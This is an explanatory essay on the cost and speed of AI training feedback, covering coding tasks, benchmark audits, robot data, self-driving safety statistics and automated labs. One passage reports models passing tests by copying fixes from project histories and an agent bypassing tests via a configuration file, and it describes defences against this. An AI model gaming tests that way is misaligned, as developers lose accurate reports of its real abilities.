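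Pretraining extracts far more information than reinforcement learning from the same amount of text. Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that each token provides about 3 bits during most of pretraining. A coding attempt of 100,000 tokens provides at most one bit, compared with about 300,000 bits for the same number of tokens in pretraining. If each of Amazon's attempts used two sandboxes, one for the work and one for the tests, its two weeks of training produced about 1.6 million verdicts. At one bit each, they would fit into 200 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo.

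The comparison exaggerates the disadvantage somewhat, because some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining concerns names, phrasing and other details that don't help it fix bugs, while the verdict is about the skill the developer wants. But generating an attempt also takes much more computing per token than reading existing text, as Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, points out in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). A person whose repair fails can also learn from the error message or a colleague's explanation. The model can use an error message during the attempt, but the only feedback GRPO uses to train it is the score.

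Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, worked out what this costs. They expected attempts to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year. With groups of 64, and at the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged for its Grok 4 model, a training run would spend

500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480

on each task. They assumed that a developer uses a task five times, which makes $2,400. The three founded Mechanize, so they have an interest in showing that developers should spend more on tasks, and the price of a token is higher than the cost of producing it. Still, one attempt comes to $7.50, which is very little for half a million tokens of practice. It adds up because the model needs so many.

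### Where the tasks come from

Coding tasks are plentiful. Prime Intellect, an AI company, offers about 198,000 in more than 20 programming languages, and *GLM-5* (2026) describes over 10,000 environments that its developers built to train one model. Developers still pay people to make more, because many automatically collected tasks are bad. *daVinci-Env* (2026) gives two examples. In one, the program should check a complete identification code, according to the bug report, but the tests cover only the first seven characters. In the other, the bug report names the file and the text to change, which leaves nothing to work out.

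At Mechanize, a single engineer builds each task, from the first idea to the finished grader. This usually takes about a week, most of it spent making the grader fair and reliable. The task has to expose a real weakness in the best current models, and new employees usually make their first tasks too easy. The company has about 35 staff. If 30 of them each finished a task every week, they would make about 1,500 a year and need more than 500 years to match Alibaba's collection.

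Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, with a few complex ones reaching $20,000. An exclusive contract costs four or five times as much as one that lets the seller supply other developers. Barber and Denain also cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, enough to buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each. That is much less than the roughly $19 billion OpenAI is projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

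Developers also still buy worked examples from experts. Barber and Denain heard that managing the experts is harder than finding them. For instance, companies have to check that contractors aren't using AI to write the answers.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, infers from this spending that AI companies don't expect to have a human-like learner soon, since such a learner wouldn't need to practice with each piece of software in advance. The best reply is that teaching a skill once and copying it to every user is cheaper than having each copy learn it on the job. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. He also overlooks that a developer that expects a much better learner in three years could still earn back the cost of training today's model, and make a profit, before then.

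AI is also starting to do some of this work. In a test on 320 pull requests, the agent that Chen and colleagues trained built a working environment with a sound verifier for 78% of them, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5. But the AI judge they use to assess task quality agrees with people only 79% of the time, so automation can increase the number of tasks faster than it improves their quality.

### When the tests are wrong

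The SymPy task from the beginning of this section describes only one bug, but the maintainers' pull request fixed three separate bugs, and its tests check all three. Models often repair the function exactly as described and still fail. GRPO would then score a correct repair as a failure, and if another copy of the model happened to fix all three bugs, GRPO would make the correct repair less likely.

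OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). These were the tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, a task from the Python tool Pylint requires a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name. In another 18.8%, including a task from SymPy, the tests required features beyond those in the description.

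OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for models, so the rate of faulty tasks is probably much lower across the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Some models evidently passed faulty tests by reproducing memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a required name recalled from the project's release notes.

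OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. An automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks among the 731, and human reviewers counted 249. A score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks, but even the lower count leaves only 531 working ones, so at least 56 of the solved tasks were broken. Models may have passed some of these because the tests were too lenient, a fault that OpenAI's two reviews found in 4.1% and 9.4% of all tasks. They may have passed others by cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

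These audits concern benchmarks, but developers make many training tasks from the same kind of pull requests, and lenient tests do more damage in training. A model that passes without doing the work gets a positive advantage, so it will do the same more often. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of an environment. An earlier agent at Amazon used a configuration file to bypass the tests. Two SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted an empty patch under Amazon's settings. Chen and colleagues rejected verifiers that searched the code for expected text instead of running it. Du and colleagues hide a repository's history while the model works, so that it can't look up the fix.

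A patch that passes the tests may still not be good enough to use. Reed cites a finding that maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Some of the rejected solutions may still fix the bug, since maintainers also turn down contributions that are untidy or hard to maintain, including many from people. But the finding suggests that models can learn to pass tests faster than they learn to write code that others want to keep.

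### Slow experiments and matters of judgement

Practice gets more expensive as tasks get longer. The calculation that gave $480 for attempts of 500,000 tokens gives $19 for attempts of 20,000, roughly the average on SWE-bench Verified. Longer attempts also take more time. According to NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study*, one training step took about seven minutes in the company's other environments, and software engineering was by far the slowest. The company wanted to train on 256 tasks at once with 16 attempts each, but its software was too slow, so it used 16 tasks with 32 attempts each.

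AI research can be much slower, even though it consists largely of programming. One popular exercise is to train a small language model to a given standard as quickly as possible, which is good practice because each attempt is short and produces a clear number. But some ideas have to be tried on a large model. Suppose each attempt requires 1,000 GPUs for two weeks. Running 16 attempts at once would occupy 16,000 GPUs for two weeks, and the pass or fail results would provide at most 16 bits of information. The developer could copy the code, reset it and check the results automatically, but the experiment would still be expensive.

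Other parts of the work have no obvious test. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests, but some involve much better design decisions. The benefit may only appear years later, when someone needs to change the program. Mechanize deals with this by combining tests with a written marking scheme that another AI applies. The AI marker can, for example, mark a model down for making an important design decision without consulting the people affected. This is more flexible than a test, but its marks aren't always consistent.

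Whoever writes a marking scheme must also know what a good answer looks like. Experienced engineers often do, so models can probably practise a good deal of engineering judgement this way. Research judgement is harder to practise this way, because the most valuable skill may be choosing which of a hundred plausible ideas to test in the next large experiment. Nobody can mark that choice until someone has run the experiment, and even then there are usually no results for the other ideas.

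## How robots and self-driving cars get their practice

A robot practises in real time with real objects, and somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt. Software developers avoid nearly all of this by copying a file. Google once tried to make practice with robot arms almost as convenient, and its experiments show what makes that practice slow.

### One attempt by a robot arm

For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues set up between 6 and 14 robot arms at Google, each beside a bin of everyday objects. Each arm had a two-fingered gripper and an over-the-shoulder camera, and approached the bin in several short moves. Before each move, a neural network estimated from the camera image which of many possible movements would most likely end in a successful grasp. After the last move, the gripper closed and the arm raised it.

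The robot checked in two ways whether a grasp had worked. If the fingers hadn't closed completely, they were probably holding something. This test could miss thin objects, so the robot also photographed the bin, opened the gripper and took a second photograph. If the two pictures differed, something had fallen out, and the grasp had worked.

Dropping the object also reset the scene, because the object landed in a new position for the next attempt. People only had to switch the system on and change the objects in the bins. The arms made about 800,000 attempts in two months. By the end, the grippers had worn down by different amounts, so the network had to learn to use grippers with slightly different shapes.

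Two years later, *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) described seven robot arms that had made 580,000 attempts to pick up objects over four months. The new system succeeded with unfamiliar objects 96% of the time, compared with 78% for the earlier approach. It needed fewer attempts because its learning algorithm was better, particularly at planning several moves ahead.

A bin of objects is about the easiest scene to reset. After a robot folds a shirt, someone has to crumple it again, and after it pours coffee, someone has to wipe the table. Judging the result is also harder, since comparing two photographs won't show whether a collar is straight.

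Suppose a skill takes a million attempts to learn, and each attempt takes one minute plus another minute to reset the scene. One robot working nonstop would need 3.8 years, while a hundred would need 14 days. A developer running a million 10-second attempts across 10,000 software sandboxes would finish in 17 minutes. If people reset the scenes for the robots, that work would take one person more than eight years full-time, and buying more robots wouldn't reduce it.

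### Contact, touch and other people's kitchens

Robots can already walk, fly and do backflips after practising mostly in simulators. Handling objects is much harder. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains that success depends on how edges and surfaces meet, on tiny deformations of the material, and on friction that varies with microscopic features of the surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

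People handle objects partly by touch. The palm and fingers of one hand contain about 17,000 touch receptors, and people can find their keys at the bottom of a bag without looking. Most robot recordings contain only camera images and joint positions. The gripper also tends to block the camera's view of an object just when the robot needs to see it. Developers often add a camera on the wrist, which improves the view but doesn't measure how hard the fingers are pressing.

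Robots also have to work in many different places, whereas a code repository behaves the same way on every server. Kitchens have different drawers, for example, and a robot that has learned to load one dishwasher may fail at another because the rack slides differently.

But the hardware is only part of the problem. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel points out that a person can learn to operate almost any humanoid or robot arm remotely within hours. The operator sees through the robot's cameras and often has no sense of touch, yet can get it to do tasks that no program can do reliably. Goldberg describes remote operation as slow work that takes great skill and patience, so a few hours are probably enough only for basic control. The operator also brings decades of experience handling objects like cups and towels. Even so, if a person can do the job with this robot's body and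 senses, a program with the same body and senses fails for some reason other than the hardware.

### The 100,000-year data gap

According to Goldberg, robots have no equivalent of the internet to learn from. He cites an estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A robot needs video paired with the motor commands that produced the movement, and almost nobody has recorded such data.

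Companies therefore make the recordings themselves. For example, an operator guides a robot through folding a towel while several cameras film it and the robot records the position of each joint. Each attempt gives a few minutes of data. In August 2025, Goldberg put the largest reported collection at about one year of recordings, which matches the more than 10,000 hours that Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, had used for its π0 model. He calculated that if companies collected one year of data per year, a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years to arrive.

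The figure shows how large the gap is, but it's a poor forecast because it's based on a constant rate of data collection. Three months later, Generalist, another robotics company, announced that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours every week. That's 31 years of data, growing by about 59 years per year. At this pace, the dataset would reach 100,000 years in about 3700. If the pace doubled every year, it would take eleven years.

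Nobody knows whether robots need that much, either. Developers now usually start with a vision-language model, which can already recognise a towel and follow an instruction, and train it to produce movements as well. The resulting vision-language-action model needs robot data only to learn how to move the towel.

Some sources of training data cost less than remote operation. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's estimate, and much of it shows people cooking or folding laundry. But software can't yet recover finger movements from ordinary video precisely enough to train robots, and a video of someone opening a jar may not show how hard they are gripping it. Companies get better recordings by paying people to wear cameras while they work, or to do chores with hand-held grippers that resemble a robot's. These methods don't require buying a robot or waiting for a slow operator,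 but the robot still has to learn to do the same tasks with a different body.

Goldberg prefers to have robots collect data while they do commercial work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has machines that sort parcels in warehouses. In four years they collected 22 years of data and sorted over 100 million parcels, or about one every seven seconds per machine. A few times an hour, a machine drops a parcel and a human operator helps. To make the machines reliable enough to sell, Ambi combined learned models with traditional engineering, such as geometric motion planning. Goldberg hopes that robots like these can gradually take on related tasks, as Ambi's did when they went from sorting parcels to stacking them. He has a commercial interest in this approach, and parcel data is fairly uniform, so robots can learn little from it about handling buttons.

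| Collection | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|
| π0, robot data | 1.1 |
| Ambi, parcels | 22 |
| GEN-0, manipulation data | 31 |
| YouTube, video without motor commands | 35,000 |
| Text and images for a vision-language model | 100,000 |

Patel mentions "millions of hours" of demonstrations, which is more than any single collection with movement data in the table. He doesn't explain the figure, which may be a guess at the industry's total.

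### What more robot data buys

Varied training data seems to help robots more than repeated demonstrations. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues collected over 40,000 human demonstrations and tested the robots more than 15,000 times. Performance in new places improved roughly as a power law in the number of different environments and objects in the training data. Further demonstrations with the same object in the same room soon stopped helping. Using this result, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time at two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects.

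Physical Intelligence trained *π0.5* (2025) on only about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing housework, recorded in around 100 homes. Most of the training data came from other robots, the web and other sources. The robot could then tidy kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen, though not reliably. It did nearly as well in a new home as a version that had practised in that home.

Harder movements still take many demonstrations. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025), operators recorded between 2,000 and 5,000 demonstrations of each of several long tasks, including folding an origami fox and packing a lunch box. The robot succeeded 79% of the time on average. On seven of eight shorter tasks, it succeeded more than 70% of the time after at most 100 demonstrations.

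Developers also let robots learn from their own attempts, as coding models do. In *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), Physical Intelligence had robots make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes, with people stepping in to correct mistakes. On the hardest tasks, this practice roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the work done per hour.

The newest results rely heavily on recordings of people. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) first trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video and the matching hand movements, which raised the average success rate of a robot with a many-jointed hand by 54%. The model's prediction error fell by about the same amount each time the hours of video doubled, so each improvement required twice as much data as the one before. Generalist reports that GEN-1, its 2026 model, succeeded 99% of the time on a set of simple tasks after about an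 hour of robot data per task.

If that holds up outside Generalist's own tests, it is the strongest evidence so far that robots can learn a new task quickly once they have enough general experience. An hour is comparable to what a person might need, but the general experience came from hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings, several times as many as a person spends awake before adulthood. Even with a 99% success rate at each step, a robot would complete a 50-step job only 61% of the time.

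### How far cars have driven

Among robots, cars have the best supply of real data, because people already drive them for their own purposes and a suitably equipped car can record the steering and pedal movements along with the video. Driving is also where robots are most often compared with people, since most adults remember how long it took them to learn.

At 25 miles per hour, Patel's teenage driver covers 500 miles in 20 hours of practice. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Sina Auto's *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (2026), Alphabet's chief executive announced in October that the total had passed 300 million. Tesla's customers had driven much further using its Full Self-Driving software, which steers and brakes while the human driver watches, ready to take over.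 Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* reported in late November that their total was 18 billion miles, about 40% of them in cities.

| Driver | Miles | Hours at 25 mph | Compared with 20 hours | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager | 500 | 20 | 1 | – |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 271 million | 11 million | 540,000 times | 120 times |
| Tesla, supervised | 18 billion | 720 million | 36 million times | 8,000 times |

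Patel says that even if the teenager's sixteen years of physical experience count as training, Waymo and Tesla needed at least three or four orders of magnitude more data than the teenager. This estimate is right for Tesla's total but ten times too high for Waymo's, unless Waymo's simulated miles are included.

Neither total measures training data. Tesla's counter adds up the trips that cars report after parking, including those made years ago with older software. A developer would gain almost nothing from training on every minute of driving on an empty motorway. The totals also include the driving that the companies did to carry passengers or sell cars, whether or not it could still improve the software.

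Tesla's greater mileage has not put it far ahead of Waymo, though its customers drive as far in a week as Waymo's robotaxis have driven in total. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that safe driving without supervision may need roughly 10 billion miles because of a "long tail" of rare situations, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026). He had earlier suggested 6 billion, according to Electrek. Tesla passed both numbers, but in October 2026 it was promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026).

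Tesla's own robotaxis have driven far fewer miles. Amar Ujala reports that they had driven about 6 million miles without a safety monitor in the car by 24 November. Tesla claimed 10 million eight days later, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether this included supervised trips. Such a sudden jump suggests that the two figures count different things.

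Waymo got further with fewer miles partly because its system has less to learn. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes cars that have laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, and that use detailed maps as a memory of each street. A separate safety system checks every planned movement against physical limits and traffic laws. Goldberg points out that a car can also request guidance from a human operator when it encounters something unfamiliar. All of this reduces the number of samples the learned part of the system needs, much as ruling out candidate rules in advance does for a spam filter.

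A teenager who has just passed the test is also a much worse driver than Waymo's software. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. The company calculated these figures itself, but from crash reports that regulators require. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) mentions a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body financed by insurers, that found 68% fewer crashes. Critics object that the average human drives an older car, so part of the difference may come from automatic emergency braking. This is a good reason to doubt the exact percentages, but automatic braking is unlikely to account for the whole 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries.

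### A comparable life and 30 hours of lessons

Comparing a Waymo system trained from scratch with a teenager learning to drive is unfair, because the system has to learn entirely from driving what the teenager picked up in the sixteen years before his first lesson.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that the comparison is unfair and proposes a fairer one. Suppose developers gave a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, then 30 hours in a real car with a little instruction. He says no known algorithm would then drive as well as a human. If one could, somebody would have used it, because this would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The brain can therefore do something that no current algorithm can, even with the same data.

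Byrnes infers this from what companies haven't done rather than from an experiment. Nobody has published a serious attempt to raise a model this way, and virtual worlds lack much of what a child experiences, including being responsible for something fragile. Still, companies have a strong incentive to solve the problem. One that could produce a safe driver from 30 hours of real driving could enter any city within days, without a fleet of test cars, and several well-funded companies have failed to come close.

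Byrnes was replying to an essay on the internet forum LessWrong. Its writer thinks much of the difference disappears once the comparison is fair. When Byrnes pressed him, the writer agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, but expected them to resemble existing methods. The writer gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of a known game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving.

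Two years is 17,500 hours, which is about 1/600 of Waymo's total but nearly 600 times Byrnes's 30 hours. So even the optimist's system would need far more driving practice than a teenager. But 17,500 hours is also a fifth of the time that a 16-year-old has spent awake, so the system might need less experience overall, if driving alone could teach it everything the teenager learned from the rest of his life. The two men disagree mainly about whether existing methods would achieve this with more computing power.

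### The computer in the car

According to the LessWrong essay, self-driving cars also need so many miles because the model has to be small enough to run on the car's own computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each, with no space left for the rest of the software. Developers typically run frontier language models on a group of eight chips with a combined 1,128 gigabytes, 70 times as much. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the teenager's brain is more than 3,000 times larger than the car's model.

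The Chinchilla law from the section on data shows how this could matter. A small model has a size penalty, A/N^α, that no amount of data removes. A developer who can't increase N has to reach a given loss by reducing the data penalty, and the last small reductions take an enormous number of miles. If the required loss is below the floor set by the model's size, even infinite driving isn't enough, and the car needs a new computer. Tesla may already have this problem with its older cars. Before the October earnings call, a question about upgrading the previous generation of computer was among those that received the most shareholder votes, and Lambert reports that the company skipped it.

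The small computer in a car probably limits how well the car can drive, but it explains much less about why the developer needs so much data. Waymo trains large teacher models in data centres, and these teach the smaller models that run in its cars. The teacher can be as big as Waymo likes. If model size were the main obstacle, Waymo could pay for more computing instead of collecting so much driving data. A giant teacher could learn from a few thousand hours of driving, then supply the small model with as many examples as it needed, in simulation or by labelling recordings.

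A research team could also put the bigger computer in the vehicle. Eight such chips draw several kilowatts, which is impractical for a family car but possible in a van. If a model of that size could learn to drive from 30 hours of practice, demonstrating it would be worth far more than the cost of the van. Byrnes rejects the idea that such a system exists and is merely too large for a car. Until someone demonstrates one, the better explanation is that no suitable learning algorithm exists.

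The two explanations also predict different things. If the computer is holding cars back, Tesla's cars should improve sharply when they get more memory, even with little new data. If the algorithm is the problem, better hardware will make the cars drive more smoothly, but they will still need many examples to learn each new skill.

### Why rare failures take so many miles

Driving is also difficult because the failures that matter most are extremely rare. Even with a better learner, a developer would need a great deal of driving just to find out whether they still happen.

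Suppose each mile carries a chance p of a failure, independently of the others. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a car has driven n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that would have made such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a self-driving car drives 300 miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once every 100 miles. It would have to drive 3,000 miles without a failure for us to be as confident that it fails less than about once every 1,000 miles.

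Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company must therefore drive

3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. To prove that the cars are twice as safe, the distance doubles.

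Waymo has now driven that far, but its cars have been involved in two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed him. Neither Waymo seems to have been at fault, but crash statistics of this kind ignore fault. With two fatal crashes, the formula becomes 6.3/n, and the required distance rises to at least 578 million miles. RAND's human rate also covers every type of road, while Waymo mostly drives in cities. And Waymo changes its software frequently, so some of the miles were driven by earlier versions.

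Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they give an answer sooner. In three of its cities, Waymo had no crash with serious injuries through June 2026:

| City | Miles driven | Upper bound from 3/n, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

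Waymo's record in Los Angeles shows that it has fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The evidence for this is barely sufficient in Austin. It is not yet sufficient in Atlanta, where Waymo has driven 8.6 million miles without a serious crash, because average human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same result. In all five cities together, Waymo had about 3 serious crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had.

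A few hundred thousand miles are enough to learn something about minor crashes, but comparisons with human drivers are difficult because robotaxi companies have to report any physical contact, while people rarely report a scraped bumper. Electrek counted 14 crashes in Tesla's first 800,000 or so robotaxi miles in Austin and put this at about four times the human rate. Infobae gives 797 reported crashes for Waymo in six months. Waymo now drives roughly 100 million miles in that time, so this is about 8 crashes per million miles, compared with 17 for Tesla. By Electrek's standard, even Waymo would look worse than a human. Comparing the two companies is fairer, and the one with far fewer miles of experience does better, though 14 crashes are too few to say by how much.

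Rare events are hard to learn from because examples take so long to collect. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million miles, a fleet has to drive about 100 million miles to record a hundred examples. Waymo (2026) reports that its fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, so collecting those examples would take almost half a year. Waymo therefore practices many rare events in simulation.

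Most people never have a serious crash to learn from. In Waymo's cities, human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once every 4.8 million miles, which is more than five lifetimes of driving. But a teenager who sees a mattress slide off a truck still brakes, because he knows what mattresses and trucks are and that hitting either at 60 miles per hour is dangerous.

The same calculation will apply to household robots. Three hundred attempts without a failure are enough to show that a robot drops fewer than one plate in a hundred. Before trusting it with a baby's bottle of hot milk, a family might want fewer than one accident in 10,000. Showing that takes 30,000 attempts without a failure, which at two minutes each would take one robot six weeks running nonstop. The result applies to the family's home only if the test kitchen resembles theirs.

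## Learning from experiments, customers and opponents

Outside programming and robotics, feedback can take anything from minutes to decades. A developer knows at once that a household robot has failed when it drops a plate, but a doctor who prescribes a pill for high blood pressure may wait years to see whether the patient has a stroke, and can never see what would have happened to the same patient without the pill. Many trials can also happen only once, and a customer or an enemy may decide whether a trial succeeded.

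The feedback times below are examples, not averages. Every field contains quicker and slower tasks.

| Field | One sample | Time to feedback | Repeatable? | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | An attempted bug fix | About 5 minutes | Yes, from an identical copy | Automatic tests |
| Mathematics | An attempted proof | Minutes for a proof-checking program; 5 years for the referees of the Kepler proof | Yes | A program or other mathematicians |
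| Laboratory biology | One mixture or cell culture | About 20 hours | Yes, but results vary | An instrument |
| Clinical medicine | One treated patient | 28 days for a Covid drug; over 3 years for blood-pressure targets | Only with other patients | The health of patients with and without the treatment |
| Company management | One product launch | 79 days for New Coke | No, customers remember the first launch | Buyers |
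| Negotiation | One negotiation | 22 months for Britain's first Brexit deal | No, both sides have learned | The other side, then whoever must approve the deal |
| War | One weapon, plan or campaign | 10 years for the Maginot Line | No, the enemy adapts | The enemy |

Mathematics is closest to programming. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) contrasts mathematics with biology, because people can often check a mathematical idea without touching the physical world. If someone writes a proof in a formal language, a program can check every step. But mathematicians write most proofs for other people, who take longer to check them. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Five years later, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. It took Hales and his collaborators until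 2014 to finish a version that a computer could check.

A doctor learns very little from a single patient, because patients recover or die for many reasons. In 2020 the British RECOVERY trial gave the steroid dexamethasone to 2,104 people in hospital with Covid and compared them with 4,321 who received the usual care. After 28 days, 22.9% of those given the drug had died, against 25.7% of the others. The drug saved roughly one patient in 36, an effect too small for any doctor to notice on a ward.

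In negotiation and war, an opponent can determine whether a plan works. Britain gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave the European Union, and its Parliament rejected the resulting deal in January 2019. France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its German border, around 1930 and learned in May 1940 that the German army could go around it.

### Why protein structures were a special case

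A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring a shape used to take a lot of work. Max Perutz began studying haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, in 1937, and took more than twenty years to find its structure. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by 2020. At a common estimate of $100,000 per structure, replacing them would cost about $17 billion.

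Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on this archive, in which each entry paired a protein's amino acid sequence with its measured structure. DeepMind also used databases of related proteins from many species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes along with a mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins gives clues about which parts lie close together. The field also had a verifier, a competition called CASP. Every two years, its organisers ask for predictions of structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, most of AlphaFold's predictions were nearly as accurate as the measurements.

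DeepMind's learning algorithm was much better than earlier ones, but it depended on protein structures that thousands of scientists had spent half a century collecting and had recorded in a common format. These samples don't go out of date, because haemoglobin still folds the way it did when Max Perutz worked out its structure.

For most questions in biology, such as which compounds will damage a patient's liver, nobody has an archive this complete. Laboratories publish their results in thousands of separate papers, use different cells and equipment, and rarely report experiments that failed. Even a change of container can alter a result. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues tested a recipe for making protein that yielded 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the tiny wells of a plastic plate, probably because less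 oxygen reached the mixture. A model that learned from both results without knowing about the containers might wrongly attribute the difference to the ingredients.

### What automated laboratories have achieved

Automated laboratories could build new archives faster. Smith and colleagues at OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to a laboratory run by robots. They wanted to make protein more cheaply from a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-up bacteria. GPT-5 chose the recipes, and robots mixed each one in four wells and usually left it to react for 20 hours. The test protein glows green, so an instrument measured its brightness to estimate the yield. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

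In six months, the laboratory tested 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The best one made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 that Olsen and colleagues had reported for the best earlier recipe. At the price of Olsen's recipe, the ingredients in each well cost only about three cents, not counting the plates and robots.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Costs fell sharply in the fourth round, after the researchers had given the model internet access, data-analysis software and Olsen's paper, but by then they had also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. They compared the result with Olsen's, not with what human chemists or an ordinary search program could have achieved using the same robots. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) reports that the paper had not been peer reviewed. The recipes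 may also be less useful for other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard test could detect only six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

Six rounds of 20 hours take five days if all the plates in a round run together, so the 20-hour wait explains little of the six months. People also had to prepare and load the materials, buy extra chemicals that GPT-5 specified, and change some of the stock solutions because identical wells at first gave yields that varied by more than 40%. Better equipment could remove much of this work, but researchers would still have to wait for the mixture to make its protein before they could see a result or discover a mistake. GPT-5 once made a unit conversion error that filled a whole plate with nothing but two sugars, and the researchers discovered it only after the robots had run the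 experiment.

Even at this pace, the laboratory could measure 170,000 recipes in under two and a half years, which is as many as there were known protein structures in 2020. So when an instrument can measure the result, building a new archive may take years rather than decades.

Cells are harder to work with than mixtures. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that began with about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast, one of the most thoroughly studied organisms. From these and new measurements, it produced 1,933 hypotheses about how amino acids affect yeast under chemical stress. The researchers tested some of them, growing ten cultures for each condition for about 20 hours, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. The system predicted that the amino acid lysine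 would make yeast more vulnerable to large amounts of sugar, but lysine protected the cells. Even for yeast, existing records weren't enough to predict the direction of the effect.

People still do some of the physical work in these laboratories. At Chalmers they prepared solutions and carried plates between machines. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, can coordinate more than 20 types of instrument, but Playtech.ro's *Inteligența artificială conduce singură un laborator din China* reports that staff still supply the chemicals and maintain the equipment.

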